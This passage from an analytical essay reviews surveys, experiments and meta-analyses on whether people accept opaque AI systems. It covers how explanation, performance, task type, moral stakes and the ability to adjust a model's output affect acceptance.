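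Narrowing the range for explanation has a similar effect. If the survey had offered only two levels, no explanation and one poorer than a physician's, and the other part-worths had stayed the same, the range for explanation would have been 0.566, slightly less than for performance. The weights would have been about 8.7 percent for explanation and 9.0 percent for performance. The finding that explanation matters four times as much as performance therefore depends on comparing a very large improvement in explanation with a modest improvement in performance.

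An American survey illustrates the same point with a wider range of performance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) had 3,000 adults choose between hypothetical clinic visits in which an AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. The survey did not vary whether the AI explained its diagnosis. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, and moving from the bottom to the top of that range made people 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, the largest effect in the survey. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1.

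Most of the effect of performance came from the lower levels. An AI as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over one that was worse. If the survey had started at that level, as the Danish one in effect did, performance would have been worth 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1). That is less than the presence of a clinician, so the same people would have appeared to care more about human oversight than about accuracy.

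The Danish survey also described performance only in words. "Significantly better" could mean one fewer mistake in 1,000 or one fewer in 10, and people who think their doctor is nearly always right may see little room for improvement. Ploug and colleagues avoided percentages because they can be hard to understand and can suggest false precision. That concern is reasonable, but without numbers, we can't tell how many extra errors people would accept in exchange for an explanation. The levels of explanation were vague too, because doctors vary in how much they explain.

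A dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, also using a form of conjoint analysis, found a smaller difference. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that explainability had a weight of 26.6 percent among patients, against 20.6 percent for diagnostic accuracy. Among patients with experience of AI, the weights were 29.5 and 16.0 percent. Like the Danish weights, these depend on the levels offered. More directly, 41.6 percent of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. For these patients, accuracy apparently could not make up for a complete lack of explanation, at least in principle.

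High accuracy figures do seem to reassure some people. Hekler and Buettner cite another survey, by Benda and colleagues, in which 76.6 percent of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable medical AI that was 90 percent accurate, and 57.8 percent were still uncomfortable when it was more than 98 percent accurate. The comparison did not include a less accurate but explainable system.

In the Danish survey, both explanation and performance mattered less than who was responsible. A black box that is significantly better than a physician, with a physician responsible for the decision, has a total of 1.900 + 0.267 − 0.836 = 1.331. A fully explained system that is only as good as a physician and bears the responsibility itself has a total of −1.900 + 1.106 − 0.319 = −1.113. By the same formula as before, about 92 percent would choose the black box. Many patients may accept an unexplained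 AI if a doctor is responsible for the result. But the survey did not specify what the responsible physician would do, and a doctor who simply signs off on the AI's decisions offers less protection than respondents may have imagined.

### What people do with an explanation they can have

Surveys record what people say they want. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people look at explanations when a real decision depends on them. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on $10,000 loans to two real applicants. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that the study had 2,512 participants and that the AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Any participant's answers might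 determine what the lender did.

Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrowers repaid, while the others' pay did not depend on repayment. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's risk rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. The explanation was free, so nobody had to give up accuracy to get it.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants asked for the rating, but only about 45 percent wanted the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the rating and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to the possible use of race and gender, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than the others.

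Chan concludes that many of the participants who avoided the explanations were choosing not to know what they would reveal. They do not seem to have been avoiding extra reading. Chan's plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), includes a version that replaced the applicants' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even, and in that version the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Seeing the explanations could also lose participants money. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it and approve both loans, which put a bonus tied to repayment at risk.

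People who ask for explanations in surveys may still be sincere. Chan's participants were deciding about somebody else's loan, while respondents in the Danish survey imagined an AI diagnosing them. The same person might skip an explanation as a loan officer and demand one as a rejected applicant. But Chan's result is a problem for policies that rely on staff to detect unfair decisions by reading explanations, because employers may pay staff in a way that discourages reading them. Applicants have a much stronger reason to read explanations, which is an argument for giving explanations to them as well.

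Chan also found that people misjudge how useful an explanation would be. In a second experiment, participants tried to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that the AI rated as high risk. They could pay to find out whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason for the rating. Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI had penalized the gap, participants now had good reason to think the rating was too harsh, but they needed the explanation to find out whether it had.

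Instead, the amount participants were willing to pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the experimenter showed them how the two pieces of information fitted together. So even when people are spending their own money, low demand for explanations is weak evidence that explanations have little use.

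## How task difficulty, domain and moral stakes affect acceptance

The people in the previous section were mostly choosing between AI systems. A larger group of experiments compares an AI system with a person doing the same job. Some have found algorithm aversion, and others have found algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Participants usually learn little or nothing about how the AI works, so these experiments are good evidence of how acceptance of black boxes varies between tasks, but poor evidence of how much transparency would change it.

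### Difficult questions

People rely more on advice when a question is hard, and slightly more still if the advice comes from an algorithm. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked about 1,500 people in three online experiments to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one. After making a first estimate, everyone saw the same number as advice and could change their answer. Some participants were told only that the advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", while others were told it was the average guess of 5,000 people.

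In the first experiment, which had 530 participants, the advice was always correct. Calling it algorithmic raised the weight of advice by about 0.11. The weight was also higher for hard photographs than for easy ones, by 0.132 for the crowd's advice and 0.168 for the algorithm's. If someone guesses 1,000 people and the advice is 2,000, their final answer for a hard photograph will be about 132 people closer to the crowd's advice, or 168 closer to the algorithm's, than for an easy one. The difference of 36 is small, but the other two experiments produced almost the same results. In the second, where everyone received both kinds of advice, the algorithm had a clear advantage only on the hard photographs.

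In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Other researchers have also found that people are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's.

Bogert and colleagues mention one earlier study in which difficulty made no difference to algorithm appreciation and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. They argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely. But the task in those experiments, counting a crowd, is tedious and has a definite right answer. Bogert and colleagues suspect that people would be less comfortable relying on an algorithm for subjective judgements.

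*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the study that gave the effect its name, similarly found that people used advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues stress that people did this although they could not see how the algorithm worked, which counts against the descriptive claim that people will not trust AI systems without transparency. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

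### Subjective tasks and unusual patients

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, argue that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice. They call a task subjective if it depends more on opinion or intuition than on measurable facts. They ran four online lab studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

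Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes the field studies, which used Facebook advertisements. In one study, the advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. People clicked on the dating advertisement more often when the advice came from a person, but the source made no difference for financial advice. The other study advertised only algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked when the advertisement also stated that studies show objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date.

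Clicking on an advertisement shows little more than curiosity, and the groups may have differed because Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement. The second result is still interesting because the advertisement changed people's view of the task without telling them how the algorithm worked. *Let the Machine Decide*, a short article by Castelo and colleagues on the same research, explains that people think machines lack emotion and intuition, and so expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with either. On this account, that expectation is why people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks.

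That expectation may be fading, or may never have applied to all subjective questions. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare provided by AI than the same care from a human, and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who thought of themselves as more unique resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or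 when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

Describing care as personalised tells patients that the system takes their circumstances into account, even though it does not explain how the system reaches its decisions. Some of the apparent effect of domain on acceptance may therefore be due to missing information. A patient who knew which facts an AI used could judge whether it had overlooked anything important about them.

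Researchers have disagreed about how strong this resistance is. In three of the experiments, people compared a human provider with an AI on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the AI. Longoni and colleagues wrote that people resisted the AI even when it performed better. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the average rating was above 4 whenever the AI had the better record.

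| Service | AI performs slightly better | AI performs much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Pezzo and Beckstead estimated that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the provider was human.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that people prefer a human when everything else is equal, and that a better record counts for less when it belongs to an AI. They said they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. Both sides therefore accept that good enough performance can outweigh the resistance. They also cite another of the original experiments, a conjoint survey in which the type of provider mattered most, accuracy came a close second and price a distant third. But accuracy in that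 survey ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and as with the Danish survey, a wider range would probably have made accuracy matter more.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026) supports the compromise. Human advice influenced participants more than AI advice did when both advisers were equally reliable, but this preference did not appear when the advisers differed in accuracy and participants knew it.

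### Moral decisions

Better performance seems to persuade people less when the decision is moral. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People preferred a human to decide, and in two of the studies they did so even when the decision turned out well. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, each survey had about 240 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the decisions included whether to grant prisoners parole.

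Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. People who held this belief more strongly were more averse to machines making decisions. This correlation could also arise if people who dislike the idea of a machine judging prisoners then describe machines as mindless. If the belief is the cause, though, transparency would do little to help, because showing how a machine reasons would not give it feelings. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of three remedies they tested.

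Transparency would matter more if people object to a machine deciding on parole because a prisoner cannot ask it to justify its decision, as they could with a parole board. There is little evidence for this. Ashoori and Weisz's comparison of meal plans and prison sentences suggests that opacity is not a special problem in moral decisions, but they did not test whether an interpretable model would reduce people's preference for a human judge.

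### What the effect sizes mean

Three meta-analyses from 2025 pool experiments of this kind. The original experiments used different scales, so the meta-analysts converted the results into a common unit, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's responses vary. A negative *d* means aversion to the AI and a positive one means appreciation. Suppose people rate AI and human advisers on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A *d* of −0.21 then means the AI's average rating is about 0.3 points lower than the human's.

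It can help to turn *d* into a probability. If responses follow a normal distribution, the chance that a randomly chosen response to the AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human is

Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *d* is 0, the chance is 50 percent. When *d* is −0.21, it is 44 percent.

That is the average in *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), which pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people and found an average of −0.15, or 46 percent. On average, people in these experiments were slightly averse to AI.

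The average effect is a poor guide to any particular task. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the full results that Zehnle and colleagues put online, 95 percent of the true effects in comparable studies should lie between −1.20 and 0.78. At the low end of that range, a response to the AI is more favorable than a response to the human only 20 percent of the time, and at the high end 71 percent of the time.

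Aversion has also shrunk. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people's beliefs about AI were about as favourable as their beliefs about humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured humans. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. Some of the change may come from researchers choosing different tasks. The newest experiments in Zehnle and colleagues' collection came out in 2023, so they provide very little evidence about people who have used today's much more capable systems for years.

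### Capability and personalisation

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to explain why some experiments find aversion to AI and others find appreciation. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), they argue that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not need personalisation. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

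The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated each for how capable AI seems at it and how much personalisation it needs. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where AI seems capable and little personalisation is needed. AI is at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, but that task needs more personalisation. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personalisation, but people do not yet think AI is good at it.

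Where both conditions held, the average *d* was 0.27, which means the AI got the more favourable response about 58 percent of the time. In all other cases the average was −0.50, or about 36 percent of the time. The gap is large by the standards of this research. It fits the individual experiments well, since counting a crowd needs no personalisation and patients who feel unusual want a lot of it.

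The fit should be interpreted cautiously. Qin and colleagues' collection includes the experiments by Castelo, Longoni, Logg and Bigman and their co-authors, so it isn't an independent check on them. The coders' ratings may not match what participants thought, particularly in older experiments. The framework also describes averages, and individual studies vary widely. When the researchers divided the tasks at the median rating, the average for the favourable group was 0.20, but the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range of −0.26 to 0.66 for 80 percent of comparable studies. Some experiments on apparently ideal tasks would therefore still find aversion.

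The supplement also has evidence on subjective tasks. Thirteen coders rated how much each decision involved emotions. Where AI seemed capable, the average *d* was 0.07 for less emotional decisions and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where it didn't, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. Emotion made almost no difference once capability was taken into account. Zehnle and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26). These results suggest that subjectivity itself matters less than how well people expect AI to do the task. This is consistent with the view of Castelo and colleagues, who also think that people avoid algorithms for emotional tasks because they expect them to do badly.

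Performance also mattered in the other two meta-analyses. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance was 0.475 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well, and −0.11 when the AI was better.

Acceptance also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. This may be one reason why Bogert and colleagues, who compared an algorithm with a crowd of ordinary people, found appreciation, while Longoni and colleagues, who compared an AI with healthcare providers, found resistance.

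### Moral questions and large consequences

The meta-analyses suggest that moral decisions and decisions with serious consequences, both often called "high stakes", affect acceptance differently. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.204 lower when the task involved a moral decision, such as a court judgment or hiring. Whether the outcome affected people other than the user made no significant difference (−0.061). Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.28 for decisions with large consequences and −0.17 for those with small ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

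The average varied more by domain. It was −0.45 for law and public safety, −0.40 for social welfare, −0.19 for healthcare and −0.12 for operations and management. Healthcare decisions can be matters of life and death, yet people were much less averse to AI there than in law. The citizens' juries likewise voted to accept unexplained systems for stroke and kidney cases but not for criminal justice.

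The finding on healthcare fits poorly with the idea that patients want personal treatment above all. But healthcare covers many tasks, and an average can hide strong resistance to some of them. Comparisons between small groups of studies can also be unreliable. For example, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people were most averse to robots, with an average of −0.83 based on only 13 effect sizes.

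### Whether the meta-analyses tested transparency

The meta-analyses cannot show that the task matters more than transparency, because hardly any of the experiments they pool gave people a transparent AI. The table shows what each meta-analysis recorded.

| Meta-analysis | What it recorded about transparency | Effect sizes with it | Estimated difference in *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Nothing | – | – |
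| Zehnle and colleagues | Whether people received an explanation of the AI | 13 of 440 | −0.01 |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the AI's working process was available to users | 7 of 287 | −0.255 |
| Li and colleagues | Whether users could see which inputs the AI used | 76 of 287 | 0.143 |

Qin and colleagues list other factors, including the type of AI, the design of the experiment and the country's unemployment rate, but none concerns transparency or explanation. Lu told MIT that dimensions other than capability and personalisation may also matter.

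Zehnle and colleagues found that people were equally averse to AI with and without an explanation. But this estimate is based on only 13 effect sizes and has a standard error of 0.12, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.23. An improvement of 0.23 would cancel out the average aversion to AI. The result is therefore compatible with explanations having no effect, increasing aversion, or reducing it more than almost any other factor in the analysis.

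Li and colleagues' estimate for the working process is even less certain, with a plausible range of about −0.62 to 0.11. For inputs, the range is about −0.01 to 0.29, so a benefit is likely but not certain. On this basis, they advise policymakers to prioritize disclosing the data that AI systems use, and warn that strict rules on explaining the underlying algorithms could hold back capable systems. The advice on data has some support, but the warning about algorithms rests on seven effect sizes, and Li and colleagues say that the lack of variation affects this variable and that it needs more research.

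More effect sizes would not entirely solve the problem, because meta-analysts compare different experiments, and researchers do not decide at random which experiments explain the AI. If researchers mostly add explanations to tasks where they expect people to resist AI, explanations will appear less effective than they are.

The meta-analyses show that acceptance varies widely among AI systems that nobody has explained. About 97 percent of Zehnle and colleagues' effect sizes come from experiments without an explanation, and these range from strong aversion to strong appreciation. This is good evidence against the claim that people will never accept a black box. It doesn't show how much people mind the opacity, because too few of the experiments offered an explanation for comparison.

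### Evidence that opacity plays a part

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) report five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. They found two reasons people are reluctant to use medical AI. People find algorithms hard to understand, and they wrongly believe that they understand how human doctors make decisions.

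Brief interventions can narrow the gap between how well people think they understand doctors' decisions and how well they think they understand an algorithm's. Cadario (2020), a poster on an earlier version of the research, reports that some interventions could make people realise how little they understood about doctors' decisions. Others made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, which increased their willingness to use it without making them less willing to see a doctor. The researchers also tested the idea in Google advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times, and the results were in the same direction.

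*Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans et al., 2019) compared a computer program with people at a task with very low stakes, predicting which jokes somebody would find funny. The program did better than strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought a human's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand. People who were given a fuller explanation of the program felt they understood it better and were more willing to use it.

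These experiments are better evidence about opacity than the meta-analyses, because the researchers changed how well people felt they understood the same system. They support a modest version of the descriptive claim, that opacity makes people less willing to use an AI even when it performs well. They do not show that opacity matters more than capability or morality, which would require an experiment that varied all three together.

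These studies also measure how well people *feel* they understand a system. Patients who overestimate how well they understand doctors could just as easily overestimate how well they understand an algorithm after reading a short explanation. A simple, reassuring but wrong explanation might increase acceptance as much as an accurate one.

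## Whether being able to change the output wins acceptance

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found in five experiments with 2,367 participants that watching a model perform can put people off using it, even when it does better than they do. A good record therefore may not win acceptance, even if it can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain, as defenders of black-box models argue.

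In the first experiment, participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same kind of prediction. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. After each prediction, they saw the right answer. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

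People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, people who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 percent of them had seen it do better. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the admissions task, and almost twice as large in a task about air travel. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but usually not in the human after seeing human mistakes. Even people who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

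Most participants who had seen neither the model nor the human forecaster perform chose the model. They knew that analysts had built it from the records of hundreds of students, but not how it weighed the facts about each student. The model was equally opaque to every group, so opacity alone cannot explain why only some groups rejected it. Opacity may have made the model's mistakes harder to forgive, but the experiments did not test this.

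### How much control people wanted

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They gave 288 people in a university laboratory nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and asked them to predict how each student had ranked on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions.

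Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model's forecasts for all 20 students or only their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits on these changes.

| Experiment | What people could change if they chose the model | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
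| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Cutting the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. On average, people stayed below the limit. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

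Participants in a fourth laboratory group saw every forecast and could change it freely, so they did not have to choose whether to use the model. They moved the forecasts by about 8 percentiles on average. In both experiments, the groups that could make changes were more accurate than the group that could not, because more of their members used the model.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether participants would still be willing to use the model after a disappointing result. They made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80 percent chose to keep using the model in some form. About 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been able to adjust them. However, the second group had not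 made any forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how hard the task was.

### Why a small adjustment helps, and what it costs

Dietvorst and colleagues started from the idea that people cannot tolerate errors they know are coming. People who can change a forecast when it looks wrong may feel able to prevent some of those errors. *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, points out that preventing errors is difficult because people usually cannot tell which of an algorithm's answers are wrong. If they could tell systematically, someone could use that knowledge to improve the algorithm.

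Under the tightest limit, someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would only reduce the average error from 17.5 to about 15.5, so people were probably not mainly hoping to correct the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily much.

This desire does not seem to be specific to machines. In a further experiment, some participants could use an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the other person's from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who used the model's from 46 to 69 percent. Control was therefore not just overcoming a special dislike of algorithms, but it may still have made up for a lack of explanation in both cases, because the other person's reasoning was hidden too.

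But people who can change a model's forecasts often make good ones worse. In the first round of the third experiment, where researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could change forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who used the model unchanged. Those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model. In the second round, people who chose the limited method were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who chose free adjustment by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves by 24.5.

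Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what people would do otherwise. Suppose their own forecasts are off by 24.5 percentiles and the model's by 17.5. If 32 percent of them use a model they cannot change, the average error for the whole group is

0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 24.5 ≈ 22.3

If letting people adjust the forecasts raises the share who use the model to 76 percent, the group still does better as long as the adjustments raise the model's average error from 17.5 percentiles to no more than about 21.5. But an organisation that can apply the model automatically would keep the error at 17.5, and letting staff make changes would probably increase it.

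Dietvorst and colleagues note, however, that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have information the model lacks. A tight limit would prevent those adjustments. A doctor who has just learned that a patient stopped taking their medicine may need to change a risk estimate by much more than 2 points.

### Control over how the model is built

People can also influence a model before it produces anything. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, which lets people change or appeal a model's predictions, from process control, which gives them a say in how developers build the model. The full study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023), repeated the earlier test of outcome control and added tests of two kinds of process control.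 Some participants could choose the training algorithm, and others could choose which facts the model would use.

Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the facts did not. Controlling both the process and the outcome worked no better than controlling one of them. The study only partly confirmed the original finding about outcome control, and the researchers describe problems reproducing results on the two websites where they recruited participants.

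Oddly, choosing the algorithm made participants more willing to use the model, but choosing the facts it used did not. Most people have some idea whether school grades should count in a prediction about a student, but few know how one training method differs from another. Unless the participants knew a good deal about machine learning, the choice that helped was probably the one they understood less. This fits the suspicion that feeling involved matters more than having informed influence, but one result from a study with replication problems is weak support.

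### Testing control and transparency together

These experiments show that many people will use a model without knowing how it works. Participants in the 2016 experiments knew exactly which facts the model used and how large its average error was, but not how it combined the facts. About seven in ten still chose it when they could make small changes to its output, and so did a third to a half of those who could change nothing. This counts against the descriptive claim in its strongest form. It does not show that control matters more than transparency, because nobody in these experiments saw how the model worked.

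Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone had the same additive model to help them, which was off by about 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. Half saw charts of how each factor raised or lowered the prediction, and the other half saw nothing of the model's workings. Because both groups had the same model, differences in model accuracy could not be mistaken for an effect of transparency.

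As in the earlier experiments, some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could change them by a limited amount (here up to 50 bicycles), and some could change them freely. The 180 people in the first two groups had to choose between the model and their own judgement. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who could not, which is good evidence that the original effect was real. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

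Bohlen and colleagues suggest that giving people a tangible sense of control may do more to overcome aversion than showing them how a model works. Their results somewhat support this, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. A rough calculation from the published shares gives an effect of between 9 and 36 percentage points for control, and between −11 and 18 for transparency. The difference between the two effects is about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 20.

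The experiment was also a fairly weak test of transparency. Participants saw the charts before they made their choice, but nobody checked whether they had studied them. The charts showed the model's general patterns but did not explain individual predictions. Bohlen and colleagues found no sign that transparency changed the accuracy gain from control, but did not report whether it changed the effect of control on people's choices. It is therefore still unclear whether people who understand a model have less need to change it.

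*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, by Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, reports three experiments that also studied both remedies. People who could adjust the system's recommendations trusted and followed it more, according to a later summary in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* by Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026). Zysk and colleagues point out that the earlier research counted freedom to depart from a recommendation as high control, while their own counted it as low control, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

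### Whether the control is real

Critics of black boxes could reply that control without understanding gives people only a feeling of influence. Zysk and colleagues came close to testing this. Their 181 participants rated three fictional job applicants, saw what they believed were an AI system's ratings, and could then revise their own. One group first set the system's priorities, such as how much work experience should count. These settings had no effect because the researchers had written the ratings in advance.

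The weight of advice was 0.30 in this group, compared with 0.06 among people who had no settings to choose. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment does not prove that fake control works. But it is an uncomfortable hint for designers that sliders might win acceptance even if they do nothing.

Real control can also fail if people do not know when to use it. In the bicycle experiment, about 165 people saw the model's predictions and could change them, and 67 of them (about 41 percent) ended up more accurate than the model. That is roughly what one might expect if their changes were little better than guesses.

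Knowing which facts a model already uses would help people decide when to change its output. For example, judges who do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime may not adjust for it. A list of the facts that the score uses would let them avoid this mistake without following the whole computation. Participants in the 2016 experiments had such a list, so the results may not apply to systems whose inputs are secret.

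People often use these systems to make decisions about someone else. A loan officer may be happier with a credit score they can adjust by a few points, but that gives the applicant no control. An applicant or patient usually depends on someone else to step in. In the Danish survey, people put more weight on a physician being responsible than on either explanation or performance.

Zysk and colleagues found some support for this indirect kind of control. In another group, participants read that an experienced colleague had verified the system's recommendations, and the weight of advice rose to 0.33. This was the paper's only statistically significant comparison, and it was only just significant. The reported test also implies a sample of 187 people, not 181, so the result needs repeating. The colleague was fictional, and participants had no way to find out whether anyone had checked the recommendations.

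## Whether opening the model makes people accept it

In Bohlen and colleagues' bicycle experiment, seeing charts of how the model worked made little difference to how many people chose it, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Several larger experiments also showed a model's workings to some people and hid them from others. The people who saw the workings usually did not follow the model more, and sometimes followed it less. Explanations seem to help more when a system has surprised people, or when experts can check its suggestions themselves.

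### One model, shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of flats. The first had 1,250 participants and used flats on New York's Upper West Side. Most participants had help from a model, a simple formula that gave each fact about a flat a fixed value and added up the results. An extra bathroom, for example, added $350,000. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight.

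The researchers built the two formulas to give the same price for each of ten typical flats, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people saw of the model, not from how good it was. For each flat, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual one, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
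|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula with eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden formula with two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden formula with eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting what the model would do, but they did not follow it more closely. Their estimates were $155,000 away from the model's on average, compared with $151,000 for people who had the hidden formula with eight facts. That $4,000 difference is tiny next to the flats' average sale price of $1.2 million. The sample was also large enough to make a big effect unlikely. A rough calculation from the published test suggests that seeing the short formula is unlikely to have brought people more than about $10,000 closer to the model.

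The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it. People who saw the long formula had the most information, but they were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own predictions were the furthest from the model's. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the detail overwhelmed these participants.

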